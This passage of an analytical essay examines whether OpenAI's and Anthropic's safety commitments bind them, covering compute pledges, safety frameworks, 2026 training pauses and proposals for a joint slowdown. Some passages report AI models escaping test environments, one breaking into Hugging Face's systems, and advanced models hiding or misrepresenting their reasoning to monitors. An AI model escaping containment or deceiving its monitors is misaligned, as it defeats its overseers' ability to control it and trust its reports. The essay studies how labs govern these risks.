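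Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. If that source is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder with a seat on the board, couldn't secure the compute budget. In either case, the compute was never really reserved, since the team had to request it from executives who were also running products.

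The wording of OpenAI's pledge gives it a partial defence. It pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to one team, and expected "many teams to contribute". It could therefore fairly count alignment work done elsewhere in the company, but not safety work on ChatGPT, because the same announcement described the new team's work as additional to that.

### What a fifth was worth

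Even if OpenAI had delivered the compute at once, the team's share would soon have become small. A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, and OpenAI's total was growing fast. After the total doubled three times, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5%.

During 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity passed its third doubling since the end of 2023, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, measures capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The table below also starts from the end of 2023.

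| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | Share left to a fixed 20,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

These shares only approximate the pledge. OpenAI probably had fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, but the chips it had "secured" may also have included some on order.

The team also never learned how OpenAI would calculate the promised fifth of its compute, according to one of Kahn's sources. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year, the pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, for a total of 80, or only 20 units over the whole period. OpenAI could have split those 20 evenly, at 5 a year, or provided 2 in each of the first three years and 14 in the fourth. A team that got 2 units in its first year therefore couldn't have proved that OpenAI was breaking its pledge.

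The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI's alignment teams may well have used a fifth of the 2023 stock of chips by now. If so, OpenAI has kept its promise on the narrowest reading. But chips were most valuable to the Superalignment team in 2023 and 2024, when the team still existed and a fifth of that stock was still a lot of computing power.

A pledge of a percentage of current research compute would keep its value, but it would cost far more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 it used roughly half its compute for research and training. If the split is the same this year, a fifth of the research half comes to $5 billion, or $200 million for each member of a 25-person team. People running ordinary experiments would struggle to spend that well. The Superalignment plan relied on AI systems to do much of the research, so it could have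 used more, but only once those systems existed. A lab worried about waste could promise 5% and let the safety team return what it can't use.

A fixed budget's share of compute spending falls even faster at Anthropic, where that spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At Anthropic's rate, a fixed budget that starts at 20% of compute spending falls to 1.25% in two years.

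### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. Its AGI Readiness team broke up in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In September, Altman had announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that this team had only seven employees and was created to promote the company's mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, but the two teams had different purposes.

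In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, moved the staff to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He had left by August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he was one of several safety leaders to leave that summer. Closing the team probably took little computing power away from safety research, but OpenAI lost a group that worked solely on its mission.

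In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new role of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics of such mergers argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

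The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which agree on much of the substance. Different senior people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The dispute is mostly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the risks together. Jain could do that if she has the time and staff.

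OpenAI still delayed capability work after the merger. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments behind the new safeguards. Models being tested for hacking skills had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Early tests of an upcoming model, Astra, also suggested very strong hacking abilities.

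OpenAI lost time by pausing, while Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. But a purely commercial lab whose models had just broken into another company would also have wanted to secure its systems before training stronger ones. The pause is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI can stop capability work than that it stopped because of its mission.

OpenAI also began to monitor its riskiest work more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and is not a share of all OpenAI's compute. Monitoring a job that would have cost $100 million adds about $20 million, so the spending grows with the work, which the Superalignment budget would not have done. But it pays for running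 safeguards, and research into better ones still needs separate funding. That research may soon matter more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that labs may need to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

By late 2026, OpenAI was relying on safety staff inside its research organisation and on occasional pauses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, also names four outside organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They may find that a safeguard is weak, but OpenAI's managers will still decide how much computing power goes to fixing it.

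### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic argued in *Core views* that safety researchers need frontier models to study. OpenAI made a similar claim when it announced a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research, an amount equal to about 80 minutes of its planned compute spending for 2026. OpenAI wrote that frontier labs are in "a unique position" to do work that depends on frontier models and a great deal of compute.

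The trouble with this argument is that it makes safety a reason to race. Suppose researchers need eighteen months to understand a model and their lab builds a better one every six months. When they finish, the lab is three generations ahead and has the same reason to build a fourth. Every rival that accepts the argument will do the same, leaving safety researchers at all the labs less time to study each model.

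Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included in a list of complaints about Anthropic the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, this would mean that only the leading lab can do safety research and that every other lab must overtake it or give up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Dario Amodei's reply from October. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment and two other items on the list better.

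Amodei's main defence was the "race to the top", his term for the idea that a lab that shows how to build AI responsibly can raise the standard for the whole industry. He wrote that the forces that push rivals to improve are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He also argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety over the past year far outweigh the complaints.

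Safety researchers need access to a frontier model to study one. A lab that also wants to set an example its rivals feel they must follow has a much broader reason to expand, because it needs to be a serious competitor. But when a leading lab relaxes its rules, it becomes easier for the others to relax theirs. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

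The research argument is stronger, because nobody can directly observe a danger that no existing model has. But it only supports having a frontier model to study, and a lab can do that without selling the model or being first to train the next one. Anthropic, for example, held back the first Claude.

If a lab builds frontier models so that it can study their safety, a good part of its research spending should go to that study. A lab that put 1% of its research compute into safety would be using the other 99% to make the models it says need study. It would help to know the real percentage, but that is difficult even for the labs.

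### Work that counts as both

Much of the difficulty comes from research that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, is an example. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The model becomes less likely to produce something harmful. It also gets better at following instructions, which customers will pay for.

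Some work is hard to classify as either safety research or product improvement. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its models, after finding that it had made the model overly flattering. Flattery is a safety problem because a model that agrees with everything may encourage a user in a dangerous plan. It is also a commercial problem because programmers need to be told when their code is broken. If three engineers spend a month removing the flattery, the lab could honestly record the month as either.

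The two aims can still conflict. Suppose the engineers' first month of work stops the complaints and increases sales. In the second month, they find that an even franker model would give fewer users false confidence about their health, but that daily use would fall by 2%. A purely commercial lab would stop after the first month, so the second month's work shows that a lab is funding safety work the market doesn't reward.

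More theoretical safety work also overlaps with capability research. The Superalignment team wanted AI systems to help people evaluate tasks too difficult for them to judge alone. A reliable method would help a lab notice when a powerful model was cheating, but it would also let the lab train models to perform better on those tasks.

Companies therefore have some reason to describe safety and capability research as the same work. When Fortune (2024) reported on the departure of many of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers, a spokesperson said the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". That may be true, but a lab that counts every improvement as both safety and capability work can claim to spend almost any amount on safety.

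In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, including RLHF and blocking misuse, from longer-term safety research. The latter includes mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. This division is imperfect, since research can later be used in products, but it stops a lab from counting all its instruction training as long-term safety research.

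### What the labs disclose

The survey also asked how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers, and the published answers appear to include none from Google DeepMind. The only headcount came from Z.ai, a Chinese lab, which reported more than ten people working on immediate product safety. The survey's evidence runs to early June 2026, before OpenAI's July reorganisation.

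Epoch AI estimates compute from financial filings, the labs' disclosures about electrical power, outside analysts' work and its own study of data centres. Its figures do not show how much compute goes to safety.

| Lab | Safety staff, from the 2026 survey | Total compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Safety's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams or projects named, no headcount | About 1.74 million | Not given |
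| Anthropic | Four teams named "and more", no headcount | About 1.19 million | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | About 1.58 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million | Not given |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed in May 2024, roughly 3% of the 770 or so employees the company had six months earlier. That figure leaves out OpenAI's other safety teams and any growth in between, so it is a poor estimate of the total share of staff working on safety at the time, and it can't be used to estimate the share in 2026.

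Publications are easier to count than staff or chips, but they are a poor guide to how a lab divides either. Labs keep much of their most valuable capability research secret but can often share safety findings without helping a competitor. Anthropic has a separate alignment blog, so a count of its main research page would miss some of its safety work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

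A lab might have 100 capability researchers who together publish 5 papers a year and 20 safety researchers who together publish 15. The safety researchers would write 75% of the lab's papers but make up only 17% of its researchers, and they might use only 2% of its research chips.

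## Setting conditions that stop training or release

A lab can give its safety researchers all the chips they ask for and still release a model before they finish studying it. To prevent this, it has to decide beforehand which findings would make it wait. The leading labs have written such conditions into safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

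Some governments now require frameworks of this kind. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the rules in California and the European Union. Since a purely commercial lab would have a framework too, a framework is evidence of a binding mission only if it makes the lab wait when its commercial interest is to go ahead.

### From a mission to a rule

A safety framework has five parts, and each leaves something to judgement. Anthropic's rules on biological weapons are a good example.

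1. **Name a dangerous capability.** One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Someone has to decide how much help is significant.
2. **Test for it.** Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
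3. **Set the required safeguard.** At this threshold Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"), which include classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone has to decide whom the safeguards must stop. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard covered. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from users who trick a model past its guards than from theft. That may be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a requirement just as it came due.
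4. **Name who decides.** Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves the first decision to the company's leaders, so at both labs people who are responsible for revenue have the first say.
5. **Settle what happens if the safeguard is missing.** The lab could stop training, withhold the model, sell it only to chosen customers, or go ahead and publish its reasons.

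The fifth part matters most, because a lab that may always proceed as long as it explains why can get the other four right without ever pausing training or delaying a release.

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings what used to take two. If models normally became 9 times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times better. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. It now says the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other things slow down, leaving overall progress steady.

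Such details may soon determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. This estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's definition covers capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline. Anthropic makes that determination itself, and in a February note on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out its previous threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

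### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

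Anthropic loosened some of the details over time. In 2024 it disclosed that it had missed a three-month deadline for its latest evaluations by three days. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. These changes were defensible, and they left the promise to pause in place.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy.

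| | Policy from 2023 to February 2026 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | To carry out a set of company plans, and to recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause | Publish the risks and explain why the benefits justify them. Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals. |
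| Rivals' conduct | By Anthropic's account, made no difference | Can justify going ahead |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels of required controls, with the higher levels mostly undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, from 2024 | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

In the first situation, Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

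Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. "Highly capable" refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that helped people make biological weapons but fell below that threshold would not trigger either duty to delay. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it could do without a policy.

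#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been crossed. The US federal government had shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness and growth. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. For the third reason, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

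Anthropic said it had rejected defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It instead admitted that it no longer intended to keep a promise, which was better than pretending to keep it.

The third reason is weaker than it looks, though. A lab that promises to stop unless it has adequate safeguards is promising to stop if they turn out to be impossible, and the promise was meant for that case. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued and left the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of a forecast, before keeping it had become a heavy burden. By its own account, it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

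Still, the earlier policy had led Anthropic to develop better classifiers in order to comply with it. The new policy may also produce some useful work, because Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on its roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chooses the goals and grades the results. It may also revise a goal it can't meet, although it says it will try not to lower one for that reason alone.

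The new policy also gives the trustees a power they lack over ordinary releases. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the trust and the board must approve the Risk Report, so the trustees could block a bad decision. However, the policy names nobody outside management to decide when the argument matters enough to require this approval. The board can also change the whole policy after consulting the trust, so even a strict rule would depend on the directors' continued support.

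### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added an exception for rivals' behaviour to its own framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows this only if the company rigorously confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, assesses that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

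OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy in that a rival must already have released something dangerous, while Anthropic can cite what it expects rivals to do. OpenAI must also announce the change. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the last one, that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, doesn't demand much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70% and still meet that condition. A third lab with the same clause could do the same, and the least careful company would then set the standard for all three.

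OpenAI would have to argue that the extra 29 percentage points of successful attempts don't matter, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. That could be true of an attacker who knows about both models and can use either, but it is less likely for someone who already has ChatGPT open.

The framework is loose even without the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met such a requirement, it rarely needs an exception.

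### What the delays cost

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back and gave safety as the reason. The cost is hard to estimate because a lab continues to sell its existing models while it delays a new one. One can estimate it roughly by assuming that all the lab's growth comes from new models, so that a delay pushes the growth back by the same number of weeks. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters. A two-week delay in a 13-week quarter would cost 2/13 of that, or about $0.5 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by roughly $5 billion over the same period.

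| Decision | Delay | High estimate of revenue lost in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About nine weeks until a general release | $3.5 billion |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | $0.5 billion for the two weeks |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | $2.3 billion |

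The true figures are probably much lower, because much of the growth comes from customers using models already on sale. But the costs could be higher if customers left permanently for a rival. Weeks matter to labs because they recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Dean Ball, quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*. If that window lasts sixteen weeks and rivals keep to their schedules, a six-week delay removes more than a third of it.

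#### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use it to secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

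The danger seems to have been at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Giving defenders a head start is a good response to that danger.

A commercial lab might have done much the same. Computing power was scarce at Anthropic, and a limited release uses less of it. News of a model too powerful to sell is also good advertising, and a wave of break-ins traced to Claude would have badly hurt business. These motives explain why a lab would restrict such a model for a while, but not whether a commercial lab would have waited nine weeks or three.

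#### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during the pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Smaller training runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones, 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

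Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a written condition working as intended. Astra's early test results suggested it might reach the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level for hacking, which brings stricter internal requirements. OpenAI slowed down and built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within thirty minutes of suspicious activity.

刘 also reports a less flattering theory from online commenters, that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell such an excuse from a real safety concern. OpenAI did have disappointing news to manage, since investors were unhappy that its revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter. But the break-in at Hugging Face did happen, and a struggling company has more to lose by slowing down. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports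 that OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

#### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company would use the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

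Amodei said that no incident forced the delay. That makes it better evidence of a binding mission than OpenAI's pause. But half of its purpose was commercial, because the weights are Anthropic's most valuable property and any competent company would protect them. Better alignment also helps sales, up to a point.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, a gain of about $260 billion at its listing valuation and more than a hundred times the high estimate of lost revenue. Investors may have been reacting to something else, especially as an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned the delay to Axios six days earlier. Anthropic also couldn't have counted on such a rise. But if announcing the delay helped raise the share price, it isn't clear that the delay was costly overall, even if Anthropic expected it to be.

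Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. The RSP didn't require it, so whether Anthropic also delays the model after this one will depend on what its leaders think at the time.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main justification for its new policy is that a careful lab could make the world more dangerous by stopping while others continue. The argument runs:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier labs do, not just one.
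2. If a careful lab pauses, less careful labs will carry on.
3. The careful lab will then fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence others.
4. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."
5. So a pause by one careful lab can increase the total danger, and the lab shouldn't promise to pause regardless of what others do.

The first premise is true but incomplete, because a lab can by itself reduce some of the dangers that come from its own models, such as a model escaping during a test.

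Some evidence supports the second premise. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. But the premise conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's belief in a "race to the top", in which rivals copy responsible behaviour. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies become much more interested in a safety practice once a few recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. If so, some rivals might copy a pause. Anthropic can answer that rivals more readily copy practices that demand little of them. That is probably true, but it means the race to the top works least well for the sacrifices that matter most.

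The third premise depends on how long the pause lasts. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months. Anthropic still became one of the leading labs, but it had fewer customers to lose then. Today, Amodei says, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single six-week delay would leave most of a six-month lead, but four in a row would use up nearly all of it.

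The fourth premise leaves out the careful lab's own effect on the pace. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the race, a pause by Anthropic might reduce the pressure on its rivals.

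#### A worked example

Suppose there are only two labs, a careful one and its rival. Over the next few years, the careful lab's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's have a 6% chance. Because these chances are small, adding them gives a total risk of about 8%. A six-week pause would let the careful lab fix its main weakness, but the rival would learn less from the careful lab's research and become slightly more dangerous as a result. During a two-year pause, the careful lab would build nothing dangerous, but it would lose nearly all its influence on the rival.

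| Careful lab's choice | Risk from careful lab | Risk from rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Six-week pause | 0.5% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Two-year pause | 0% | 9% | 9% |

All these numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Pausing alone makes the world safer when it reduces the lab's own risk by more than it increases everyone else's. In this example, the short pause lowers the total risk, while the long one raises it. If the short pause also eased the race and cut the rival's risk to 5.5%, the total would fall to 6%.

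The careful lab has to estimate the effect on its rival, and it has a financial reason to estimate high, even if its leaders are sincere. If it thought a six-week pause would add 2 percentage points to the rival's risk instead of 0.3, it would expect a total risk of 8.5% and decide not to pause.

The argument therefore works against an unlimited promise to pause even if rivals don't, which is close to what Anthropic made in 2023, but it doesn't justify making no promise to pause. A lab could commit to pausing for up to eight weeks per model whenever a required safeguard was missing, and make any longer pause depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's November delay suggests that it could withstand such a pause. OpenAI's Charter goes much further on paper by promising to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first.

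### Slowing down together

If pausing alone is dangerous because rivals carry on, the natural remedy is for everyone to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

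In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. ABC News reports that the controls would block labs from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This closely resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every lab. Amodei is being consistent, since he objects only to stopping alone. But unless Congress acts, no lab will be bound by either the pledge or the law.

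Anthropic has begun to follow one of the proposals voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait fourteen days before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of even the shorter period, which gives a rough idea of how much delay it will accept when other labs don't have to do the same.

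Labs that agree to delay new models together run a legal risk, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. On 18 September, days after the first calls for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting one, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

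The suit gives labs good reason to be careful about private agreements, but it doesn't excuse them from acting alone, because a company that independently decides to delay its own model has agreed to nothing with its competitors. A lab that says it can't pause alone because of its rivals, or with them because of the law, would have to wait for Congress before pausing at all. But it could still make the short pauses that would reduce the danger whatever its rivals did.

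### Models that staff don't want released

By late November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release some of their internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

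Some employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed pretraining. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of people, and both companies accepted in their replies that there is a problem.

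One option under debate was to keep the strongest models inside the labs. A lab would lose sales, but this would hurt it less than it seems, because a model that speeds up research is valuable even if no customer uses it. Keeping models inside could also leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

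A condition that stops only the release of a model therefore misses some of the most serious risks. Anthropic's policy covers internal use, but mainly by requiring disclosure. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within thirty days. It can use the model during that time, except that it must now wait fourteen days before using the model to help build its successor.

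## Turning down revenue that conflicts with the mission

A lab that turns away a customer, or a whole line of business, loses that revenue for as long as the refusal lasts, whereas a lab that delays a model by six weeks can still sell it afterward. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the "real test" of a company like Anthropic will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A lab that cares only about profit can still publish a mission statement, but it has no reason to copy a refusal that loses money.

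A lab that refuses a contract usually gives up less than the contract's full value. If the work would have brought in $100 million a year but required $60 million in chips and staff, the lab gives up $40 million a year. If chips are so scarce that it can sell the same capacity to another customer at the same price, it gives up almost nothing. The refusal may also attract subscribers, or researchers who would otherwise have joined a rival. If those gains are worth $25 million a year, the net cost falls to $15 million. If the lab then quietly takes the contract after two years, it has given up $30 million in total, about four hours of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

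Whether a refusal is evidence of a binding mission also depends on what the lab's leaders expected when they refused. If they expected it to ruin the lab, it is good evidence even if it ended up helping sales. Ruinous losses from a refusal they thought would cost nothing are evidence of bad forecasting instead.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of what is known about the conflict that followed comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court treated nearly all of these facts as undisputed.

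Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the military, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

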